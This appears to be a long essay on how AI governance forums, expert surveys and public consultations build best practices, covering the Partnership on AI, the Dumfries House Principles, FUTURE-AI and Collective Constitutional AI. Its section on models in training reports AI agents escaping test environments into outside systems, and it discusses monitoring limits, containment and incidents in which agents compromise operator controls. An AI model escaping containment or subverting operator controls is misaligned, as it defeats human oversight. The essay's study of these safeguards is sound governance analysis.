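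Companies provided 53% of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The previous year's report put the corporate share at 80%, but its three revenue percentages match its three spending percentages exactly, so one set may be a mistake. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a further $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders. The Partnership also discloses conflicts to readers. A sample *Funding Disclosure* names Apple as a donor and adds that an Apple employee sat on the board when the work came out.

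The partner list in the 2025 report includes the American Civil Liberties Union, UNICEF, the BBC and many universities, as well as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, which make up half of the White House accord's signatories, are not on it.

### How the Partnership wrote its synthetic media framework

In February 2023, the Partnership published its framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. The framework is the fullest example of how the organisation tries to turn discussion into practice.

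1. The Partnership's staff worked with a steering committee, a small group of invited partners and other experts that meets regularly.
2. They consulted more than 50 organisations over about a year, circulated drafts and took public comments.
3. The final text gave separate recommendations to those who build the tools, those who create media with them, and those who publish or distribute the results. A toolmaker can put a hidden signal in a file, for example, but a social media platform decides whether viewers see a label.
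4. Ten organisations endorsed the framework at its launch, among them Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok. Partners did not have to endorse it, and organisations outside the Partnership could.
5. Each supporter had to write a public case study on how it had applied the framework to a real situation.

The Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* reports 16 case studies, one of them by the Partnership itself. The first set dealt with transparency, consent, and harmful and responsible uses. The second covered "direct disclosure", or telling audiences through a label or other visible signal that AI made or changed what they are seeing. Google and two civil society organisations, Meedan and Code for Africa, supplied the last three in 2025. Excluding the Partnership's own study, the total is 18, the same as the number of supporters, so each supporter appears to have contributed one.

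That is a better record than most voluntary schemes have, because the supporters had to produce something outsiders could read. But each supporter described particular cases of its own conduct, so a platform could honestly describe labelling one fake video well while missing thousands of others. The Partnership could learn more by asking every platform for the same figure, such as the share of AI-generated videos in a random sample that were labelled.

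The list of supporters is also short, at 18. Amazon, Apple and IBM, which helped fund the Partnership at its start, did not publish case studies. The Partnership has more than 100 partners, but some have little to do with synthetic media, so a fair adoption rate would count only the organisations that build the tools or distribute what people make with them.

### Guidance on releasing foundation models

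In October 2023 the Partnership published draft guidance on safely deploying foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. A working group of developers, researchers and civil society organisations helped to prepare the draft, and the Partnership took public comments on it until January 2024.

A developer using the guidance chooses the description that best fits its model's capabilities and release plan, and receives matching recommendations. Developers of small models for narrow tasks therefore receive fewer recommendations than developers of frontier models. The guidance advised developers of frontier models to begin with staged release and restricted access. This suits developers of closed models better than developers of open-weight models, who can't recall a model after releasing it. The Partnership returned to that problem in 2024, when it held a workshop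 with the software platform GitHub where more than 50 experts discussed safeguards for open models.

The Partnership later studied what 13 providers, including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, disclose after releasing their models (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). More information is available than ever about how people use the models and how the models might affect jobs, but the prevalence of harms and serious incidents is still unknown. Only seven of the 13 providers appear on the Partnership's 2025 partner list, so if it wanted common reporting, it would have to persuade many companies that aren't on the list.

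The missing figures on harm are probably the ones the public most needs, but they are also the most likely to embarrass a company. A company that published its count of serious incidents would look more dangerous than a rival that kept its count secret, even if the rival's models were less safe. A convener can reduce this problem by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing them all on the same day.

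### ABOUT ML and the internet's example

The Partnership had tried a more open process in 2019 with ABOUT ML, short for "Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles". It sought agreement on how developers should document their data and models, to turn the general principle of transparency into a routine task.

The Partnership on AI's *How ABOUT ML Taps Collective Wisdom* says ABOUT ML's organisers were inspired by how many internet standards developed. Anyone could join a public online forum. The Partnership published a "version 0" draft, took comments until 14 September 2019 and planned to reopen the discussion with version 1 in January 2020. An expert steering committee advised on updates. The Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington contributed its Diverse Voices process, which seeks comments from communities that the technology affects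 but policymakers rarely consult.

This openness slowed the work. The Partnership published three reports on pilots of ABOUT ML in 2024, five years after the first draft. In the pilots, organisations assess their current practices, choose which systems to improve and report on the results. Such trials can show that a practice is workable and which parts cause trouble. But organisations that volunteer are likely to be more willing than others, so the trials are weak evidence of how many would adopt the practice without help.

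ABOUT ML also lacked the pressure that leads companies to adopt internet standards. If a company's equipment ignores a common protocol, its customers notice at once because they can't exchange data with everyone else, but a company that documents a model badly can still sell it. ABOUT ML copied the open forums and numbered drafts used for internet standards, but the pressure to adopt its documentation practices would have to come from buyers, insurers or the law.

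### What the Partnership can show in 2026

Governments have used the Partnership's work. Its 2024 report lists citations by several US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Partnership also contributed to the EU's code of practice. The citations show that officials found the work useful, but not that it changed how any company released a model.

The Partnership on AI had more than 150 partners by July 2026, up from 128 in 2024. When it announced two new projects that month (Partnership on AI, 2026), its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that responsible AI "does not lack principles" but does lack proof. The Partnership's Global AI Progress Hub, due to open to the public in spring 2027, will collect organisations' accounts of what they have done and the results. An annual report will then assess the evidence.

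The hub has the same weakness as the case studies if organisations choose what to submit. The early contributors the Partnership named, BBC StoryWorks and New America, do not develop frontier models. The annual report could correct for this by recording which companies declined to answer and including evidence from outsiders. It will also assess some companies that help fund the Partnership, so it would be more credible if the Partnership published the criteria before seeing the answers.

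### Why Access Now resigned

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had joined hoping to influence how companies behaved. Instead, it said, civil society's role was shrinking, and it had seen no sign that the Partnership had changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also supported a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, while Amazon, one of the Partnership's founders, had sold facial recognition to the police.

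These are two different complaints. A forum can address the one about consultation by changing its procedures, for instance by requiring each company to reply in writing to objections. The dispute over facial recognition was partly about values. A forum that needs broad agreement between a seller of a technology and a group that wants to ban it will probably recommend safeguards, which implies that the technology is acceptable in principle. Access Now could reasonably conclude that it would achieve more by campaigning.

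The Partnership defends its model by saying that partners contribute to its conclusions but no single partner dictates them. This addresses the fear that one company could suppress a finding, but not Access Now's main complaint, which was that companies didn't act on what they heard. The public case studies that the Partnership introduced later come closer to addressing that complaint, because supporters have to explain what they did. The Partnership has also published guidance on involving the people AI affects.

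In *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026), an account of its July meeting in Geneva, the Partnership on AI has since conceded that governance gatherings, "including our own", are often prohibitive for civil society and for participants from the Global South because they cluster in expensive cities. Paying for people's travel and time would help them attend, but it would not give them more influence over a company once they arrived.

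### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI works in a single sector, which makes good deployment easier to define. Its early participants included large health systems, such as the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health, and Microsoft and Google. It has developed a "model card" that summarises a medical AI tool's purpose, performance and limits, and it has promoted a network of laboratories to test such tools. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals. The coalition can therefore reach hospitals through an organisation whose approval they already want, an advantage the Partnership on AI lacks.

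It also means a bias in the guidance could do more damage. In 2025 officials at the US Department of Health and Human Services, including the deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, accused the coalition of favouring large incumbents over start-ups. The coalition replied that its members included many start-ups and that it wrote voluntary guidance and did not seek to regulate anyone.

The reply answers only part of the criticism. Start-ups can belong to a coalition and still have little influence over it, and voluntary guidance can become compulsory in practice if hospitals refuse to buy a tool without the recommended tests. Those tests would then add a fixed cost that burdens the smallest companies most. A health system that develops its own AI would also have a conflict of interest if it ran a laboratory testing competing tools.

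But large companies' involvement doesn't prove that they captured the process. Good testing requires patient records and specialists that large hospitals have, and weak testing would hurt patients whatever the size of the developer. The officials also had a political interest, because their administration wanted lighter regulation of AI. It would be more useful to know what a test costs companies of different sizes, what outside interests its drafters had, and whether any objections from start-ups changed the text.

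### The Dumfries House Principles

On 17 September 2026 King Charles III hosted AI leaders at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that runs discussions on international affairs, organised the meeting. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) reported that about 30 guests were expected and that a royal official had said the King would listen and not give his own views. But in his opening remarks the King called AI's development "deeply concerning" as well as intriguing, and asked whether people needed "sufficient means of control", according to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026).

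A monarch can bring together people who might refuse an invitation from a rival or a regulator, and King Charles has no AI product to sell. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), pointed to the prestige of Buckingham Palace and to Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China.

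After the meeting, Ditchley developed a text in confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December, 78 days later. ABOUT ML took longer to get from its first draft to its second. But outsiders could read ABOUT ML's drafts, whereas they can't tell which sentences of the Dumfries House text a company asked Ditchley to change. The King said the drafting had involved robust debate and some disagreement, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), but Ditchley did not say in its announcement what the participants disagreed about.

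Newspapers and websites reported that technology companies had agreed to the Dumfries House Principles on AI or signed up to them. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), lists no signatories. It says contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies, as well as from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy. Contributing to a text is a weaker commitment than endorsing it, which is weaker than promising to follow it.

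George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, and John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, publicly welcomed the Dumfries House Principles. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called them an important contribution, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, called them timely. The announcement doesn't quote anyone from Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued at the September meeting that it was up to individual companies to develop AI safely, so his attendance did not mean he wanted common rules.

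The headings are broad enough for people with opposing policies to support them.

| Heading | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|
| "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" | Which models are at the frontier, and what a prudent developer would refuse to do |
| "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable" | Whether companies answer to courts, governments, shareholders or users |
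| "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate" | Which stakes are ultimate, and which person is accountable |
| "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design" | How safe, and what developers must disclose to whom |
| "The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly" | What share is fair, and who would pay to correct an unfair one |

The other headings cover AI as an engine of progress, the need for it to serve people and the environment, the extension of the principles to the physical world, and hopes for better work and education. The third heading in the table is a call for accountability, while Osborne spoke of people being "always in control". Accountability does not guarantee control, because a hospital can accept legal responsibility for an automated decision that nobody on its staff could have stopped.

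The "practical implications" beneath the headings go further. According to Thesis9, which relies on Politico's reporting, one of them calls for a way to appeal to a human against the weightiest decisions that involve AI, in fields such as health, justice, education and security. This is close to a best practice. To make it checkable, a hospital or court would need a list of the decisions open to appeal, a deadline for the appeal, and a rule that the human reviewer can overturn the result.

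Ditchley wanted to describe human values and limits against which people could judge their choices, not to write a system of regulation, and it said the principles could not resolve questions such as AI's ultimate form. Thesis9 argues that journalists and campaigners can still quote the text against a company that welcomed it and later removed any way to appeal to a human. Quoting it will work best against OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose representatives praised the text by name, and less well against companies that only sent someone to the talks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

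### Signs that a forum is failing

A single departure is weak evidence, because members leave for many reasons. The Chinese technology company Baidu also left the Partnership on AI in 2020, and the Partnership has grown since. Departures are more worrying when they come from one side, or when several members give the same reason. A forum that loses its critics may find agreement easier, so growing membership and unanimous texts can hide the problem. Conveners can look for it by interviewing members who leave and, with their consent, publishing their reasons.

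Vague wording is easier to catch before a text is published. The convener can describe a realistic case, such as a company that releases a frontier model after two weeks of outside testing, and ask each participant separately whether the company followed the draft. If half say yes and half say no, they have agreed on wording but not on a practice. The convener can also ask each company to name one thing it would have to change. If none of them can, the text may only describe what they already do. It could still help bring other companies up to the same level, but it won't restrain the ones taking part.

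Members who praise a text but don't adopt it may have found it too costly or unclear, or may never have meant to follow it. A convener can more easily tell which reason applies if it sets a deadline, perhaps a year after publication, for every member to report that it has adopted the practice or explain why it hasn't. The Partnership's case studies did part of this, but only for organisations that had already volunteered as supporters.

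Companies may also stay in a forum while making the important decisions elsewhere. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were already partners in the Partnership on AI when they founded the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic in 2023, and Google and OpenAI have now discussed a standards body with Anthropic. They may have good reasons, since a smaller group can share sensitive technical information more safely. But the civil society groups that have equal seats on the Partnership's board don't automatically get seats in the new bodies.

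## Establishing what experts already agree on

Once a convener has recruited its participants, it needs to know which practices they already support, so that meetings can focus on the rest. It can survey experts once, survey the same experts repeatedly until their answers settle, or compare the policies that companies have already published. None of these methods will show what the public wants, which may be quite different.

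### Asking once

In a one-round survey, the organisers list practices, decide who counts as an expert, ask each expert to rate every practice independently, and count the answers. This takes weeks rather than years, and respondents who answer anonymously can contradict their employers. A survey can show which practices meet little opposition, but not whether respondents would still agree after hearing a good objection.

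*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports such a survey, conducted in April and May 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The researchers asked what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. They defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 experts from AGI companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere, and 51 (55.4%) replied.

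The respondents rated 50 statements, 20 of them optional, on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). Schuett and colleagues took the statements from companies' current or planned practices, published proposals and conversations with experts. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per rating.

On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices reached 98%, which means that all but one person agreed:

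- assessing risks before deployment
- evaluating models for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning third-party model audits
- red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults
- restricting unsafe uses
- monitoring deployed systems
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it

The least popular idea, with a score of 0.4, was that a company should notify other AGI companies before deploying a powerful model. The most disputed idea was that companies should avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing model, though only 16.2% disagreed with it.

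Company staff agreed with the statements more than anyone else, although they would have to do the work. This may be because many of the statements described things their employers already did or had announced. Agreement also varied between statements, which the averages don't show.

| Statement | Company staff | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 50 statements | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
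| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify affected parties before deployment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Accept scrutiny from other AGI companies | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Company staff were the least supportive of telling the government about a new model, as their commercial interest would predict. Despite that interest, they were the most supportive of giving outside researchers access. None of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant, and two of the groups had only 13 members each. The overall averages did differ significantly, but the test treated each rating as independent. One person's ratings tend to be similar, so the test probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

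### What "third-party audit" leaves open

Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed that companies should commission third-party model audits, but two who ticked "strongly agree" could have had very different audits in mind. Suppose one pictured two outside testers trying a model for a week with the access an ordinary customer has, and the other pictured ten auditors working for six weeks with internal logs and test results. The first audit takes 10 person-days and the second takes 300, so at $2,000 a day they cost $20,000 and $600,000. If the company orders the small audit once a year, it pays $20,000, but if it orders the large one before each of six releases, it pays $3.6 million.

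The scope of audits is just as unsettled. In the same survey, audits of models scored 1.8, while audits of a company's governance, meaning its procedures, scored 1.3. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out similar choices for auditors who report to the company itself. Access to technical information makes an audit more reliable but increases the risk of a leak. Staff auditors expose fewer secrets than an outside firm but are less independent. Frequent audits stay relevant but slow down the teams that build the models. The parties would also have to decide who reads the results and whether a bad result stops a release.

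Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised the level of agreement. They called this "a feature, not a bug", because it identifies practices that others can make concrete. That is a fair defence of using the survey to choose topics, but the 98% doesn't measure support for any particular audit rule, because nobody voted on one. To measure support for a real rule, a convener could describe two or three versions, state the cost and delay of each, and ask respondents which they would accept.

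### Comparing what companies have published

Instead of using a questionnaire, researchers can also read the companies' own policies. They choose which companies to include, list the elements to look for, and record which policies contain each element and the exact wording. This shows what companies are willing to say publicly under their own names, which is stronger evidence than an anonymous rating, but it doesn't show whether they follow their policies. Companies also read one another's policies, so similarities may reflect copying rather than independent agreement.

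METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of companies that promised to publish them. Sixteen companies made that promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published a policy. None of the twelve is Chinese, so a practice they all share may still be missing from a large part of the industry.

In the first edition, from August 2024, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, like the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But companies can set their thresholds at different heights. One might act when a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, and another only when it can help a trained biologist. A count of policies that contain a threshold would include both, even though the companies disagree about when to act.

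The companies may also agree with one another but differ from professional risk managers. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares company frameworks with risk management standards. Those standards have well-developed terms and practices that industries such as aviation and medical devices have tested over many years. However, the standards for AI predate general-purpose models, and their publishers update them less often than companies update their frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that new safety practices at frontier developers often fit badly with established risk management, or may even undermine it.

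### What companies adopted after 2023

Companies have adopted the popular practices unevenly. Evaluating models for dangerous capabilities is now normal among the developers that METR studied, since a capability threshold is useless unless someone measures the capability. SB 53 has made large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any of the companies had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. In September 2026, the signatories of the White House accord promised internal controls and a board committee, but it is too early to judge whether they will keep that promise.

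Outside testing is common but not guaranteed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. But the institute can't compel a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its access has been under threat. In November 2026, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, and mandatory incident reporting. Incident reporting had scored 1.7 in the 2023 survey.

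Assessing risks before training scored 1.6 in 2023, when Schuett and colleagues could find no public information about whether companies did it. More than three years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI described this as a goal, admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, and said it was still working on a framework.

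Companies seem to have moved faster on practices they can carry out themselves than on those that give an outsider power over them. The survey scores don't predict this difference, because third-party audits were about as popular as risk assessments.

### Asking repeatedly

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It lets experts respond to one another's reasons without meeting. A typical Delphi study runs as follows:

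1. The organisers choose a panel and decide, before anyone votes, what share of it must support a proposal for the proposal to pass.
2. The panellists rate each proposal anonymously and explain their ratings.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary of the ratings and the reasons, and reword proposals that people found unclear or too strict.
4. The panel rates the proposals again. The rounds continue until each proposal has passed or failed, or until the ratings stop moving.

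Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous professor. Setting the threshold for agreement before the vote stops the organisers from choosing one afterwards that their favourite proposals meet.

Suppose a panel of 20 counts 75% support as agreement, and 12 panellists (60%) support an outside audit before every release. In their comments, five of the eight opponents object only to audits of minor updates. The organisers change "every release" to "every release of a more capable model", and 17 panellists (85%) support the new version. The panel now has a more precise rule than a single survey would have produced, and a record of why the wording changed.

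A proposal can pass without anyone changing their mind. If the organisers leave the wording alone and five opponents get bored and drop out, the original 12 supporters make up 80% of the remaining 15, which is enough for the proposal to pass. Organisers should therefore publish how many people left between rounds and how they had voted. Some panellists may also move towards the majority only because they are tired of being asked, which Resnick would not count as agreement.

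### FUTURE-AI

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir and colleagues, 2025), published in the medical journal *BMJ*, is a large example from health care of experts agreeing on a guideline for making medical AI trustworthy enough to use. The consortium behind it dates from 2021 and has 117 experts from 50 countries, including AI scientists, clinical researchers, ethicists and social scientists. Over two years, they combined a literature review with a modified Delphi survey and online meetings. The meetings let members argue directly but made the process less anonymous than a pure Delphi study.

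According to the 2023 preprint of *FUTURE-AI*, the consortium began by collecting the requirements that authors often call essential for trustworthy AI. It grouped them by theme into six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Their initials, followed by "AI", form the guideline's name.

Grouping can hide the kind of disagreement that Jobin and colleagues found behind shared principles. The consortium, for example, put non-discrimination and equity together under "fairness". Suppose doctors have long missed a disease in one group of patients, and a hospital sets its software to flag that group at a lower level of suspicion. Two people who both voted for fairness could disagree about this setting. Someone who cares most about equity might approve, while someone who understands non-discrimination as treating every patient by the same rule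 might not.

The 30 best practices beneath the principles are more specific. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for specialists who carry out ultrasound scans, picks out several that apply almost directly to their daily work. They include logging the AI's predictions alongside the clinical decisions, checking the quality of inputs and outputs, training users, and auditing the tool periodically for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change. An inspector can easily check whether a hospital keeps a log, but "periodically" is open to interpretation, since a hospital that audits its tool every five years could claim to comply.

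The number of items in FUTURE-AI changed during its development. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on judging the value of AI in radiology, describes a version with 28 items, while the BMJ published one with 30. A hospital that writes FUTURE-AI into a contract should therefore specify the version. Under one of the 28 items, developers should define a tool's intended use and its users' requirements, allowing for differences between hospitals in their patients, machines and computer systems.

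### Practices for models still in training

The 2023 survey mostly covered what companies should do around a model's release. By autumn 2026, attention had moved to earlier stages, after AI agents escaped from test environments and entered outside systems.

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. Risks now appear during development, before there is a product to test. The institute proposed the technical practices and controls it considered most urgent, and offered to work on them with developers and other governments. It said it was not trying to impose requirements, but it hopes the resulting practices will later inform formal standards.

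Evaluation is probably the most settled part of this work. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an international network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluating AI. The members still spent part of their meeting in Seoul on unsolved problems in evaluating agents.

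Monitoring is less settled. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new, that researchers understand their limits poorly, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. A company can promise to monitor its agents, but nobody can yet say with much confidence how many serious incidents the monitoring will catch.

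Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, were more specific about what to do when an incident happens. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices and uses "super intelligence" to mean the most advanced AI systems. The practices range from preparing technical controls and staff, to detecting and shutting down unwanted activity, to notifying the government and informing the public. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work.

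The agencies also define an incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, without being instructed to by the operator or an attacker. This definition excludes hijacked agents, which need different remedies. Companies could use it to count incidents in the same way if they also agree on which actions are significant.

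### Model specifications

A model specification, or model spec, is a document in which a developer describes how its AI models should behave. It might cover when a model should refuse a request or whose instructions it should follow when two people disagree. Developers in several countries now publish model specs, but they have had little independent guidance on how to write them.

In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) try to establish what experts already agree on about model specs. The paper has 15 Chinese and Western authors, and the Safe AI Forum published it in November. They consider some matters ready for guidance: what a spec is good for, what kinds of content it can have, and how a developer can write one and put it into practice. They also list eight open problems, all about writing specs for safe and desirable behaviour.

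Developers can agree on the format of a spec without agreeing on its contents, so it is sensible to separate the two. For example, two companies could both include a section on political questions, but one could tell its model to give an opinion while the other forbids it. A shared format would still help outsiders find the two rules, compare them and test whether each model follows its own.

The mix of authors matters because METR's comparison covered policies from twelve companies, none of them Chinese. If researchers from China and the West can agree on how to write a spec, rivalry between their countries need not prevent a common technical practice. But the authors wrote as researchers, and their agreement doesn't commit any company to adopt the guidance.

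### Who picks the experts

The organisers of surveys and Delphi studies choose the panel, so they could produce agreement by inviting people who already agree. Schuett and colleagues admit that they probably favoured experts they knew and that they leaned strongly towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance. They suggest that later surveys include safety engineers, social scientists who study technology, and specialists from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

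Company staff made up about half of the respondents and gave the highest ratings, so they may have raised the average. But counting staff, academics and civil society equally only lowers it from 1.39 to 1.35. Non-response could matter more. Fifty respondents, or 98%, supported third-party model audits. If all 41 people who didn't reply were against them, support among those invited would be 54%, which is still a majority. The true level of support is probably between these two figures.

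Calculations cannot recover the views of people the organisers never invited. Respondents also proposed 50 practices that were missing from the list, and only two of these came from more than one person.

FUTURE-AI drew on a wider range of professions and countries, but people who join a consortium to write a guideline probably already believe that one would help. Industry panels have a bias too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on early best practices for safety evaluations draws on experts from the forum's member companies. These experts know the most about running such tests, but their employers have to pay for whatever they recommend.

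A better check is whether panels with different organisers reach the same conclusion. In September and October 2026, OpenAI, the AI Security Institute and the three US agencies all called for stronger precautions during training. Their agreement is more persuasive than a call from any one of them, but their opinions are not independent, because the institute works with industry and with the NIST centre that helped to write the American practices. A panel of aviation safety engineers that had never worked with an AI company would strengthen the case more than a fourth body with similar ties.

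### When agreement runs ahead of the evidence

Experts can agree on a practice before anyone has shown that it works. In a 2023 survey, 98% of respondents said that companies should monitor their deployed systems. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute was still warning that researchers poorly understood the limits of many monitoring techniques. These positions are compatible, because the respondents endorsed monitoring without claiming that it would succeed. But a company could cite the 98% figure and let customers assume that its monitoring works.

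Medicine has more experience of testing expert recommendations, but it has the same problem with AI. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for specialists who take images of teeth and jaws, notes that few prospective studies have tested AI tools in real clinics. A tool that performs very well under controlled conditions may fail with a different scanner or different patients. The guide therefore treats FUTURE-AI mainly as a way to anticipate what a trustworthy tool will need.

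The evidence is even thinner for frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and attributes this to the speed of technical change. It sorts the open problems by type, because different types need different responses, and identifies who is best placed to work on each.

Lawmakers who wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm, but if they act too early they may lock in rules that don't work. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies the term to California. It presents the state's SB 53 as a partial solution, because the law makes companies disclose evidence about risks and lets public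 bodies check their claims.

A convener can do something similar without a law. It can publish two ratings for each practice, one for how many experts support it and one for how good the evidence is, as panels that write medical guidelines often do. If a practice has strong support but weak evidence, the convener can recommend it for a limited time and state what evidence would change the recommendation. For monitoring, it might ask companies to plant known violations among their agents' actions and report what share the monitors catch. If the share were low, or fell with each new model, the convener would have reason to withdraw the recommendation or ask for other safeguards, no matter how many experts had voted for it.

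## Bringing in the public

Experts can estimate how many faults an outside audit would catch, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept for the benefits of AI. They are also more optimistic about AI than the public. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. Similar shares of both groups, 55% of the public and 57% of the experts, wanted more control over the use of AI in their own lives.

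Pew gathered these answers in 2024, and AI has advanced a lot since. The gap between experts and the public also doesn't show who is right. Experts know more about what AI can do, but many earn their living from it, and the public sees more of its effects in ordinary workplaces. Still, a convener who consulted only experts would hear a much more hopeful view than most people hold.

### Four ways of asking

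An opinion poll asks a sample of people fixed questions. In online voting, participants vote on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. In a deliberative forum, participants receive briefing materials, hold discussions in small groups and can question experts before giving their views. Consultation with affected groups seeks out the people a system will affect most, such as workers whose tasks it will take over. Consultation differs from including civil society groups in the drafting because the people consulted usually don't write the text.

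| Method | Cost | Whom it represents | What participants learn | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Low: minutes per person | The population, if the sample is good | Almost nothing | Whoever paid for the poll |
| Online voting on statements | Low to moderate: organisers also have to moderate the statements | The population if organisers recruit a sample, otherwise whoever turns up | What other people propose, but seldom why | The organiser, though a counting rule fixed in advance can limit its choice |
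| Deliberative forum | High: hours or days per person, plus experts and materials | The population, apart from those unwilling to give up the time | The main arguments on each side, and some facts | The sponsor, unless it has promised to act on the result |
| Consultation with affected groups | Varies: building trust with a community can take months | The people most at risk, not the population | How the system works, if the company tells them | The company, unless the group can refuse, as a union sometimes can |

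If an organiser pays participants $20 an hour, a 15-minute poll of 1,000 people costs $5,000 in payments, and a ten-hour forum for the same number costs $200,000, not counting staff or experts. For $200,000 the organiser could instead poll 40,000 people. That would cut the margin of error from about three percentage points to half a point, but the respondents would know no more about the question than before. A poll is therefore good value for a question people have already thought about, such as whether they want a label on AI-generated videos, but not for one on which few have had any reason to form a view, such as how long outside testing should last.

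### Writing a constitution by vote

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, used online voting to write the rules for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) wrote that they believed it was the first model trained on principles from such a process.

They built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a developer writes a list of principles, the "constitution", and trains a model to prefer responses that fit them. The more common method trains a model on thousands of separate judgements by paid raters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than those judgements. The experiment ran as follows:

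1. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. In total, participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.
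3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals that they thought a constitution could not carry out, which left 275 statements.
4. They ranked the statements by support across opinion groups and took them from the top until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
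6. They trained two models that differed only in their constitution. One used the public's and the other used Anthropic's.

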